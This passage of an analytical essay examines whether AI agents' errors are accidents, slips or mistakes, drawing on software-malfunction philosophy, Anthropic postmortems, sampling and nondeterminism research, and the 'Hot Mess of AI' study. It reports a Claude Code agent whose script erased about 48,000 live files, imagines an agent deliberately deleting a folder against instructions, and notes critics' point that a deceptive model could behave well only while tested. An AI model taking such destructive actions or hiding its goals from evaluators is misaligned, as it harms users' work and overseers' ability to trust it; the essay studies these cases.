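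The argument's first premise, that a computer does only what its builders' instructions make it do, is therefore true of abstract machines but false of the ones in data centres. Its second premise, that whatever only follows instructions does nothing by accident, is also doubtful. Turing wrote that machines often surprised him because he had hurriedly worked out what to expect and taken risks. He thought people who denied that machines could surprise us wrongly assumed that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-digit number and replied with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next answer from its earlier ones.

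But surprise alone doesn't make something an accident. A defender of the program argument can say that the surprised programmer made the error by not thinking hard enough.

### Whether software can malfunction

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) gives the most careful defence of that reply. It distinguishes two ways for an artefact to fail. An artefact dysfunctions if it doesn't do its job, and misfunctions if it does its job but has avoidable harmful side effects, like an oven that cooks well but damages the kitchen floor. A screwdriver can be worse than others of the same design because its tip is faulty. But all copies of a program contain the same instructions, so one copy can't be less reliable than another unless the hardware differs.

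Suppose a programmer means to multiply x by y but types a plus sign, so every copy of the program adds. Floridi and colleagues hold that we should judge a running copy against addition, which is what its code specifies, so the copy works perfectly and the programmer made the error. They treat a 2008 update to the online game *EVE Online* the same way. The update used a file called boot.ini, which is also the name of a file the operating system needs to start up, and several thousand computers would not start. In their view, no copy was malfunctioning, because every copy had the same flaw. They accept only that a program as a whole can misfunction in a loose sense, if a comparable program could do the same job without the side effect.

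This conclusion depends on which standard is used. The adding program is faultless by its code but faulty by the specification that the programmer was supposed to follow. Floridi and colleagues judge the copy by its code and the designer by the specification, which leaves only hardware and people to blame. A customer who asked for a program that multiplies and got one that adds could reasonably judge both by the specification, and say that the program went wrong.

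A language model can be judged by at least three standards: whether the computer produced the probabilities that the weights specify, whether the output is of the kind the developers were training for, and whether it did what the user asked. A malfunction is a failure to meet the first standard. When the agent from the folder case deletes clients-b on three runs in 200, this is not a malfunction, because the weights specify that rate. The user can still call each deletion an error. "Design error" describes these deletions poorly, because nobody typed 0.015 into the model the way the programmer typed the plus sign.

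Floridi and colleagues consider an objection about compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's code into instructions a chip can run. If a compiler mistranslates correct code, the program fails even on a sound chip, through no fault of the program's designer. They answer that the compiler is also software, so the malfunction should be attributed to the compiler, whose failures are also design errors.

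In reply, de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reconstruct the argument and reject two assumptions they find in it: that software is self-contained, and that it fixes the behaviour of the machine it runs on. They think modern software and computer architectures are too complex for either assumption to hold. Performance can vary without a hardware failure or design error, and there is often no single answer to what failed or who could have anticipated it.

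### Claude's corrupted tokens

In August and September 2025 Anthropic investigated users' complaints that Claude's answers had got worse. Its explanation, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), described three overlapping faults in its systems. Willison (2025), in *17th September 2025*, quotes the company as saying that these infrastructure bugs alone were responsible, and that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. One fault sent requests to the wrong servers, and affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August (InfoQ, 2025). The other two interfered with the choice of tokens.

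One of these began on 25 August, on servers that used TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. It worked like this:

1. The model's weights, applied to the context, specified a very low probability for a Thai character in the middle of an English answer.
2. A misconfiguration caused an error in a step that was meant to speed up token generation. The faulty step occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should rarely appear.
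3. The software chose a token using the corrupted probabilities.
4. The user saw Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, or a syntax error in a piece of code.

The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. It did not affect people who used Claude through other companies' platforms, which is good evidence that the weights were not the cause.

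The third fault is almost exactly the compiler case that Floridi and colleagues imagined. Software that runs a model can save time by considering only the most probable tokens, a method called top-k, and an approximate search for those tokens is faster still. Anthropic changed its token-selection code in late August, and the change triggered a hidden bug in the compiler for its TPUs. InfoQ reported that the resulting error affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic later switched to an exact search.

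In the folder case, suppose a faulty search leaves "a" off the list and the software rescales the remaining 0.02. The probability of "b" rises from 0.015 to 0.015 / 0.02, or 75%. The agent would delete the auditors' files on three runs out of four, although the model had assigned by far the highest probability to the right folder. This would be a malfunction, and an accident as far as the model is concerned, though someone reading the agent's plan and its command would probably call it a slip.

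Floridi and colleagues could still describe both faults as errors by the people who configured the servers and wrote the compiler, and they may well be right. But this doesn't support the program argument's conclusion that nothing happens by accident, because the engineers did not intend to produce Thai characters, and the model's weights and training gave no reason to output them. Hardware faults are an even bigger problem for the program argument, because they can happen without anyone's instructions causing them. Floridi and colleagues give the example of a cooling fan that stops, so that the processor overheats and melts.

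The policy argument also has trouble here, because it assumes that every output is drawn from the model's own probabilities, and some outputs on the affected servers were not. Its defenders could sensibly limit the argument to models that are served correctly, but they would then have to accept that some of a system's outputs are accidents.

Software outside the model can also change what the model reads. Anthropic described a case from its programming agent, Claude Code, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026). On 26 March 2026 the company released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning from a session once, after the session had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but could no longer read the reasoning behind its earlier choices, and users complained of forgetfulness,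 repetition and odd uses of tools. Anthropic took over a week to confirm the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

Whether that was a lapse depends on whether we count the harness as part of the agent. If we do, the agent had its reasons and lost them, which is a lapse. If we count only the model, the loss was an accident, because the model did nothing wrong with the text it received. Anthropic also traced some of the complaints to two changes that worked as its engineers had specified, so the mistakes were human. One change lowered the default amount of reasoning, which the company later called "the wrong tradeoff". The other told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and coding quality fell.

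### Different answers at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same model and context should always produce the same text. In practice, they often don't. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through Qwen3-235B at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. The completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, according to *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, an essay based on the research.

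The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the first sum rounds to 10²⁰. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

A model server processes several users' requests together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its long sums, and therefore how it rounds them. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Willison's *11th September 2025* (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that this varying load is the main reason nearly all such services give inconsistent answers. Many people had blamed the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel calculations finish, which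 is a real effect but not the main one here.

When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant operations with versions that give the same result for any batch size, all 1,000 completions matched. LMSYS built on this work to offer consistent output in its own serving software. The replacements are slower than the usual operations, which are designed for speed.

Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied, so they wouldn't affect the original folder case. But if the model gave "a" a probability of 0.4900001 and "b" 0.4899999, rounding could reverse their order. Whether the auditors keep their files could then depend on how many other people were using the server.

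Nothing has malfunctioned in that case. The chip rounds as its designers intended, and neither order of addition is the correct one. This supports de Haas and Houkes's claim that performance can vary without a hardware failure or a design error. It also creates a problem for the forum commenter recapitated, who held that computers make mistakes only because of floating-point bugs, since this rounding is normal floating-point arithmetic.

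The deletion was only partly an accident, however. The busy server explains why the agent deleted the wrong folder on this run and the right one on the next, but not why the model rated the two folders about equally when the user had said which to keep. That part of the error came from the model, as it does when software deliberately samples at random.

### When a folder changes after the check

Even a model that runs without error on working hardware can destroy the wrong files if the world changes at a bad moment, such as while an agent is clearing out clients-a, which the user no longer needs.

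| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | The agent lists the contents of clients-a and finds 300 old invoices, all of which have copies in the archive |
| 14:02:13 | A colleague's filing program moves this week's contracts into clients-a |
| 14:02:14 | The agent's command deletes clients-a and everything in it |

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes acts first. The agent had a sound plan, its belief about the folder was true when it checked, and its command matched the plan. The contracts were still lost by accident, just as Austin's second donkey died by accident although the gun worked properly. Every instruction ran as written, so the second premise of the program argument is false even for a machine that never malfunctions.

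We can test for this kind of accident by asking whether the same command would have been harmless if the world had stayed as it was when the agent last looked. If so, the change caused the loss. In the table, a deletion at 14:02:12 would have removed only invoices. Relying on an out-of-date note isn't this kind of accident, because the note was already wrong when the agent read it.

The test is too lenient if the agent last checked the folder long before deleting it. An agent might check the folder, wait two hours for the user's approval and then delete it without looking again. The contracts would still have arrived after the check, but a shared folder can easily change in two hours, so the agent should have looked again. The test is also too lenient if the agent had read in a log that the filing program runs every minute. It could have renamed the folder so that the program couldn't find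 it, then checked the contents before deleting them. Calling the deletion an accident becomes less convincing as such precautions become easier and the reasons for them more obvious.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

A reported loss from September 2026 raises the same question about a fact that was true from the start. A developer said that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported the claim and noted that it came from a Reddit post its author had since deleted.

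The fullest account is a Russian news report, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026). The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror (a second copy) of a project on a Windows computer. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to other places on the disk. According to the developer's analysis, the script followed the junctions into the working project and erased the files it reached there, leaving the junctions themselves intact.

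The script logged 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer believed the other 48,218 were live files. The losses included part of the folder where Git, the version-control program, kept the project's history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. When the script finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read, and wrote *'I broke something'*, which Fadilpašić (2026) used as a headline.

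SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the same cause, but it relies on TechRadar, which relied on the post. The articles that agree therefore all rest on one person's account, and Antipov points out that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The explanation is still plausible, because the figures are consistent and a script that treats junctions as real folders would do this kind of damage.

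If the account is accurate, this was a mistake, like the shooting of Austin's first donkey, rather than an accident in the narrow sense. The script did what it was written to do, but it was written on the false assumption that everything reachable from the mirror belonged to the mirror. The junctions were already in the mirror when the agent wrote the script, so nothing changed between a check and a deletion.

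Missing the junctions was a mistake rather than bad luck, because the agent could have found them, even though they are easy to take for folders. Windows labels junctions in its ordinary directory listings, and a trial run that only counted the files to be deleted would have returned 55,550, more than seven times the number in the mirror. The agent also had good reason to look, because it was about to run a new script that permanently deleted files on a disk holding live work. A careful human programmer might have missed the junctions too, which could make the agent's mistake more excusable.

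A loss is more plausibly an accident when no reasonable check would have revealed the fact that led to it. If another program had added the junctions just after the agent searched the mirror and found none, the loss would have been the same kind of accident as the one with the contracts. A failing disk that reports the wrong contents for a folder is a harder case. The agent checks the folder, gets a false result and deletes live files because of it. It acted on a false belief, as in a mistake, but the belief came from broken hardware, and checking again might have produced the same false result. "Accident" seems the better word, because the disk failed and the agent's decision was sound given everything it could find out.

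## Random sampling and errors that vary from run to run

Two runs of the same agent can differ even when the hardware works and nothing on the disk changes, because the software usually draws each token at random. According to the policy argument, an unlucky draw is not an accident, so the three runs in 200 in which the agent deletes clients-b are as much its own doing as the other 197.

Judging that argument requires some detail about how temperature changes the probabilities, and who sets it.

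### Temperature and a one-in-a-thousand token

A model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature. The sum covers every token, so the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by a small T widens the gaps between scores, which favours the leading token, while a large T narrows them and makes unlikely tokens more probable.

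Suppose only two tokens are possible, a safe one and a harmful one, and the harmful one has a probability of 0.001 at temperature 1. The odds of drawing it are then 1 to 999. At any other temperature T, the formula gives odds of (1/999)^(1/T).

| Temperature | Odds of the harmful token | Its probability | Chance of at least one in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1/999)² | about 0.000001 | 0.1% |
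| 1 | 1/999 | 0.001 | 63% |
| 1.5 | (1/999)^(2/3) | about 0.0099 | over 99.9% |

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and at temperature 1 it has a 0.1% chance of sampling the harmful one. Over 1,000 independent runs, the chance of sampling it at least once is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 makes the harmful token almost 10,000 times as likely on each run, although the weights and the context stay the same.

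Lowering the temperature makes a model's output more consistent, but it protects only against errors that were improbable to begin with. If the model is choosing between two tokens and the harmful one has a probability of 0.6 at temperature 1, that probability rises to 0.69 at temperature 0.5, and at temperature zero the software picks the harmful token every time.

Operators can also rule out unlikely tokens altogether. A setting called top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, and discards the rest. In the folder case, the model gives "a" a probability of 0.98. If the operator sets the total to 0.95, the software keeps only "a", and the agent cannot write clients-b at that point.

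### The trembling hand

Game theorists can describe a player who chooses one move but makes another. In *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, Selten (1975) imagined that players have a tiny chance of making an unintended move at every turn, as if their hand had trembled. He wanted to exclude strategies that are sensible only if nobody ever errs, so he kept those that still work when there is some chance of error, however small.

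Game theory also uses probabilities to describe deliberate choices, in what is called a mixed strategy. A footballer taking penalties might aim left on 60% of kicks and right on 40%, so that the goalkeeper can't predict the direction. The kicks to the right are less common, but they aren't errors, because the player means to take some of them.

The policy argument in effect treats all of a model's probabilities as a mixed strategy, while someone who calls the rare deletion an accident treats the small probabilities as trembles. We can't tell which is right from the probabilities alone, since a probability of 0.015 could be part of a mixed strategy or a tremble.

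There is a good case for calling the bad draw an accident. The model had finished its calculation and strongly favoured the right folder when a random-number generator, which is not part of the neural network, selected the wrong one. With a different random number, the same model reading the same text would have deleted clients-a. Similarly, in Austin's second donkey example, the man aimed well and something else spoiled the result. The operator's choice of temperature strengthens the argument. The harmful token in the table appears about ten times in 1,000 runs at temperature 1.5 and about once at temperature 1, so roughly nine of the ten are due to a setting that the model did not choose.

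Defenders of the policy argument can reply that the tremble is a departure from a move Selten's player has chosen, while a language model may have no chosen token apart from its probabilities. The random draw made this run go wrong, but the weights determined which errors were likely. They gave "b" a probability of 0.015 and almost none to thousands of other tokens that would have been just as wrong. Temperature can magnify only an existing tendency to write "b".

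I think the reply succeeds against the word "accident" but doesn't save the policy argument.

An error can come from within an agent and still go against what the agent was trying to do. Mehserle's own habits led him to draw the gun, even though he was trying to do something else. The argument assumes that an output can be an accident only if it came from something other than the model's own probabilities. The same assumption, applied to people, would mean that they never make slips.

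A random-number generator is also part of any agent that samples, because the network alone can't issue a command. So if the agent's plan named clients-a and the draw produced "b", "slip" is a better word than "accident". If there was no plan to depart from, neither word fits. When an agent has to name a new folder and gives two equally good names a probability of 0.5 each, its choice is arbitrary but not an error.

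An agent can also allow for its own trembles. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, discuss a version of Selten's idea in which players allow for other people's trembles but not their own. They find some of the resulting play odd, because a player who could secure her preferred payoff now may instead risk making an error later. An agent that might write the wrong folder name could make a backup before deleting anything. If it doesn't, and it then deletes the wrong folder, the loss results from both the unlucky draw and the failure to plan for one.

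### Single tokens that change the whole answer

A wrong letter in a command does its damage at once, while other tokens matter because they affect what the model writes next. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for "forking tokens", single tokens where drawing an alternative would lead to a very different outcome.

They tested GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on seven tasks, with 30 questions from each. For every question they did the following:

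1. They had the model write one answer, always taking the most probable token.
2. At each position in that answer, they listed the alternatives that had a probability of at least 5%.
3. They swapped in each alternative and had the model finish the answer 30 times.
4. They recorded the final answers, weighted them by probability, and used a statistical model to find positions where the mix of answers changed abruptly.

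The researchers found at least one abrupt change in 63% of questions that required the model to join the last letters of several names, in 43% of questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and in none of the questions about coin flips. They also estimated how likely a sampled answer was to reach its end without drawing a token that would greatly change the outcome. This probability averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task.

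One question required the model to name an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome for the first few dozen tokens. Then the model wrote that the actress was Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967, and from that token on nearly every continuation ended with the wrong name. If the software had drawn "Robin" instead, the outcome would have been different.

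Some forks are in less obvious places. In a problem about the cost of electricity, the most likely final answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening bracket and $504 if it was the word "by". Both were wrong, although the correct answer, 21, had been the most likely when the model started writing.

Whether an error is random is a separate question from whether it departs from what the agent was doing. On one physics question, a model wrote an equation that works out to 8.9, the correct answer, but then gave the result as 9.8. When it chose the first digit of the result, "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. Software that always takes the most probable token therefore gets the question wrong every time, while sampling at temperature 1 would give the right digit on 29% of draws. The model may have favoured 9.8 because it is the familiar figure for the acceleration due to gravity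 at the Earth's surface. The error looks like a slip because the model's answer departed from its own working, but it can happen without a random draw.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three more examples in which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, went wrong without any random draw. In one, the model wrote "There are 4 friends" and then a comma, the most probable token, and its solution left out the host, whose birthday it was. When the researchers weakened a pattern of internal activity that favours common tokens, the model wrote "invited" instead of the comma, which had already been among its top three choices. It then counted the host and got the answer right. These examples don't show how common such errors are.

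Forks are probably rarer than the original study might suggest. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on two models with 8 billion parameters each, collected 200 continuations at each step instead of 30, and 1,000 for a couple of questions. Most of the apparent jumps from token to token then disappeared, because they had been noise from taking too few samples. The mix of answers was stable for long stretches and changed sharply at a few points.

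Those points are hard to spot by looking for tokens where the model's prediction was uncertain. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) explains that a model may give similar probabilities to "company" and "company's", though the choice makes no difference to the answer. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) found that the most common forking tokens in competition mathematics were variables, digits and signs such as "=" and "−". On one set of problems, 83% of forks came during or just after a key step in the reasoning.

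Bigelow and colleagues also compare models with people. If someone telling a story says that Billy woke up in a "hole", meaning a "hotel", they are unlikely to change the story to fit, but a language model might. They suggest that people usually have some plan before they speak, whereas models may generate text without one unless they have something like a hidden chain of reasoning. Agents that reason before acting do have something like this, and Claude's early "rabbit" feature suggests that some planning happens even without written reasoning.

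Suppose an agent is planning which folder to delete and, by bad luck, samples "b", which makes the plan name the wrong folder, clients-b. The agent then explains at length why clients-b should be removed, and removes it. The command matches the plan, so the record looks like a mistake based on a false belief, although the belief began with one improbable token. An investigator could discover this by rerunning the agent from just before that token.

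### The "Hot Mess" study

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used repeated runs to study whether very capable AI systems, when they fail, will consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended or will be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no particular goal. The researchers did the work through a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

They borrowed a standard result from statistics, which divides a model's average error into two parts:

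Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. Statisticians usually estimate the two by training a model many times, but Hägele and colleagues kept the same trained model and ran it many times on each question. They defined error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions in a set:

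Error-incoherence = total variance / total error

If the right answer to a question is A and a model answers C on every run, all of its error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. Error-incoherence approaches 1 as the model's average answer gets closer to the right one while individual runs still give wrong answers.

The researchers generally used at least 30 samples per question. For the multiple-choice tests, they gave the model ten different sets of example questions and ran it three times with each. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which were current in the summer of 2025. The main experiments covered five kinds of task:

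| Task | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU, multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge | How much probability the model gave to each answer |
| SWE-bench, which asks an agent to fix real software problems | Which of the automatic tests the agent's code passed |
| Multiple-choice questions on safety, such as whether the model would accept being modified | Whether the answer was the one developers want |
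| The same safety questions without answer options | How much the meaning of the answers varied |
| A synthetic task, in which small models imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function | How far from the lowest point the model ended up |

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or with the number of actions an agent took, on every task where the researchers could measure it. Answers to the open-ended safety questions, which have no single right answer, also varied more as reasoning got longer. In an example chosen for its high variance, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between two answers on almost every run.

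Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check, the researchers split the runs on each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer runs were much more incoherent. The researchers found a similar result on SWE-bench when they compared runs with many actions to runs with few.

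The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the researchers describe the second trend as noisy. In the synthetic task, bias fell much faster than variance as models grew, but even the largest model had only about 5 million parameters. The paper also includes an earlier survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent.

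Giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for most models. Averaging several answers worked better. When the researchers averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and bias didn't change. They note that averaging is often impractical for agents, which can't undo an action and try again. But an agent could sample its command several times before running it. If each sample in the folder case has an independent 0.015 chance of naming clients-b, a majority vote of three would name it about once in 1,500 runs.

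Hägele and colleagues forecast from these results that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal that developers never trained for. Their blog post imagines an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, so the plant melts down. They don't conclude that such systems would be safe, and they warn that models may consistently pursue badly chosen goals that developers did train for. They think this problem deserves relatively more attention.

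### Whether the study overstates its case

RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, made the most detailed criticism in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. RobertM accepts that the researchers could fairly have reported a link between incoherence and task length, but objects to the name of the measure, the account of model size and the forecast.

Error-incoherence doesn't measure whether an agent can keep to a purpose, which is what coherence in an agent ordinarily means. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is close to 100% because almost all of its error is variance, but it hardly ever errs and could be extremely good at pursuing a goal. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as highly coherent.

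RobertM says the abstract is misleading because it stresses the cases where coherence got worse with model size, while in most of the experiments it stayed the same or improved. For Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. RobertM also gives little weight to the synthetic task, where the smallest models had a large bias because they couldn't do the task, not because they could do it but were aiming at something else.

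RobertM's most serious objection is that none of this supports predictions about superintelligent systems, and that the paper more or less assumes away AI systems that deceive people about their goals. Hägele and colleagues can answer part of this, because their measure would register a system's consistent pursuit of a hidden goal as bias. But a deceptive system might behave well whenever researchers are testing it, and then there would be no error to divide into bias and variance.

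*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the finding about length. A question might have only one answer that anyone could defend in two sentences, but several that someone could defend in two pages. Longer reasoning about such a question would lead to more varied answers from any model. Comparing long and short runs on the same question can't rule this out. The correlation can still help predict when errors will be inconsistent, but it isn't good evidence that long reasoning makes models lose track of what they are doing. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes splitting incoherence into three kinds of failure.

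One of the researchers replied under RobertM's post, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that parts of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. The researcher suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team then changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" in the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI*. In the blog post, they replaced the claim that scale doesn't imply "supercoherence" with the narrower claim that larger models' errors won't necessarily be more coherent. They also added a paragraph explaining that the method needs a well-defined right answer and so can't reveal much about open-ended or hidden goals.

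The researchers kept the forecast about industrial accidents but now call their results "a piece of evidence" for it, which is still generous. The experiments give good evidence that longer runs go wrong in less repeatable ways, which helps anyone deciding whether to rerun an agent after a failure. But "industrial accident" also suggests that nobody meant the harm to happen, and a measure of variance can't establish that.

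### A deliberate act that scores 99%

The simplest case is an act that an agent either does or doesn't do, such as deleting clients-b. Let X be 1 on runs where it deletes the folder and 0 on runs where it doesn't. The right value is 0. If the agent deletes the folder with probability p, then, measured by squared error:

- Error = average of (X − 0)² = p
- Bias² = (p − 0)² = p²
- Variance = p − p² = p(1 − p)
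- Error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p

For a single yes-or-no act, error-incoherence is the proportion of runs on which the agent doesn't do it. An agent that deletes the folder on three runs in 200 scores 98.5%, and one that deletes it every time scores 0%. The same formula applies to each automatic test in the SWE-bench experiment, where the act is failing the test. Hägele and colleagues used a different measure, based on logarithms, for their main multiple-choice results. The numbers differ, but a rare yes-or-no act still scores close to 100%.

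Suppose that on 99 runs in 100 an agent keeps clients-b as instructed. On the other run it reasons that the disk is nearly full and the user will probably never check, so it deletes the folder. The agent violated the instruction for a reason, but its error-incoherence is 99%. A second agent always plans to delete clients-a, but on one run in 100 an unlucky draw makes it write clients-b. It also scores 99%. The two agents differ in what they wrote before the command, which the score doesn't measure.

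The same is true of people. A cashier who steals from the till on one shift in 100 would score 99%, but nobody would conclude that the thefts were accidents. The footballer deliberately kicks to the right on some penalties and not others.

Combining several situations makes the measure more informative, but it still doesn't reveal intention. Imagine two agents that researchers test 100 times in each of 100 situations:

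| When the agent does the harmful act | Harmful acts in 10,000 runs | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| On 1 run in 100, in every situation | 100 | 99% |
| On every run in one situation, and never in the others | 100 | 0% |

The score reflects a real difference between the agents, since we can predict when the second will cause harm if we know the situation, but not when the first will. Still, either agent might be acting for a reason. The second might have a hidden goal that it can pursue in only one situation, or it might have a false belief about that situation.

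The formula also means that a model can become more "incoherent" just by improving. If it cuts its rate of some error from 50% to 10%, its incoherence score for that error rises from 50% to 90%, even if the remaining errors have the same cause as before. Random guessing can also score lower than the rare errors of a model that is nearly always right. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random scores only 50% by squared error, because its average answer is far from the right one.

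The score also depends on the operator's settings. A model that assigns a harmful token a probability of 0.6 at temperature 1 scores 40% at that setting, 31% at temperature 0.5, and 0 at temperature zero, apart from the small variations that rounding can cause. The lower score does not mean that turning down the temperature made the harm more intentional.

A low score therefore doesn't prove that an error was intended, just as a high score doesn't prove that it was an accident. An agent that reads the out-of-date note about the auditors may delete clients-b on every run, which gives it an error-incoherence of 0. It intended to delete that folder each time, but not to delete files the auditors needed.

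## Slips and lapses: a sound plan carried out wrongly or forgotten

When an agent deletes the wrong folder, an investigator has to compare the deletion with the plan the agent was carrying out to find out whether it was trying to delete that folder. Counting how often such deletions happen can't show this.

### A test for a slip

An agent's action is a slip if three things are true:

1. The agent had a plan that suited its goal.
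2. When it acted, its context still contained the plan and the information needed to carry it out.
3. The action contradicted both.

Suppose the agent in the folder case leaves this log:

| Step | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks the agent to delete old client folders but keep the one the auditors need |
| 31 | The agent opens an email in which the auditors ask for clients-b |
| 32 | The agent writes that it will keep clients-b and delete clients-a |
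| 33 | The agent issues a command that deletes clients-b |

Deleting clients-a would have given the user what they wanted, so the plan was sound. The email and the plan were both in the context at step 33, and the command contradicted them, so the deletion was a slip.

The same deletion would have been a mistake if the email had been out of date. It would have been a lapse if the software had cut the email and the plan from the context before step 33, and an accident if the model had written clients-a but a faulty program had altered the name.

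The investigator also has to rule out a change of plan. If the agent had written between steps 32 and 33 that the auditors could manage without their files, the command would have carried out a newer plan, and the deletion would be a violation.

The test requires only that a plan normally guides what the agent does. It doesn't depend on why the model wrote "b" or on whether the agent has intentions in the full human sense. Whether the written plan is the one that guides the agent is a separate question.

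### When a habit takes over

The driver in Norman's example who set out for the fish store but arrived home made what psychologists call a capture error, which means doing a familiar task instead of a less familiar one that begins the same way. People on their way home therefore seldom end up at the fish store. Similarly, in Amaya's account of the Mehserle shooting, the officer drew the weapon he had practised with most.

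Language models can make errors that look much the same. In an old riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash, the father dies, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. People have given chatbots an altered version that states that the surgeon is the boy's father and then asks who the surgeon is. Some chatbots have still answered that she is his mother. They give the familiar answer because the altered riddle shares most of its wording with the original.

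This is a slip if the model notes in its reasoning that the surgeon is the father and then answers "mother", because the answer contradicts information the model was using. If the model treated the riddle as the usual one from the start, it made a mistake: it misunderstood the question and correctly answered a different one. The physics answer of 9.8, which followed working that came to 8.9, is a clearer slip.

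In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly familiar text influenced GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The procedure is the same either way, so a person who followed it carefully would do about equally well on both. McCoy and colleagues attributed the difference to the models' original training, which rewards them for predicting probable text.

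The 2026 experiment in which a small model left the birthday host out of its count supports the same conclusion. The researchers intervened in the model's internal activity, so their result gives more direct evidence about the cause of the error than the cipher scores, which can only suggest a cause.

A preference for familiar answers can also produce mistakes. Schneier and Sanders observe that models sometimes guess a well-known place such as "America" when a question concerns somewhere more obscure. They compare this to the availability heuristic, people's tendency to rely on whatever comes to mind first. The guess is a mistake if the model has no correct information about the place for its answer to contradict.

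### Failing to carry out a supplied plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tried to separate bad execution from bad planning by giving models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. The task worked like this:

1. The prompt contains a dictionary in which common five-letter words stand for whole numbers between −99 and 99.
2. On each turn, the researchers give the model one word.
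3. The model looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total and writes the new total, without any reasoning first.

The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without an error.

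A small error rate is enough to produce this result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes t steps without an error with probability p^t. The number of steps at which its chance of a perfect record falls to one half is:

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of having made at least one error after about 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time reaches the same chance after about 693. Qwen3-32B's result corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn.

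The formula holds only if accuracy stays constant, but in the experiment accuracy fell as the task went on. This may have happened because the models had more text to process, or because that text included their own earlier errors. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with invented ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

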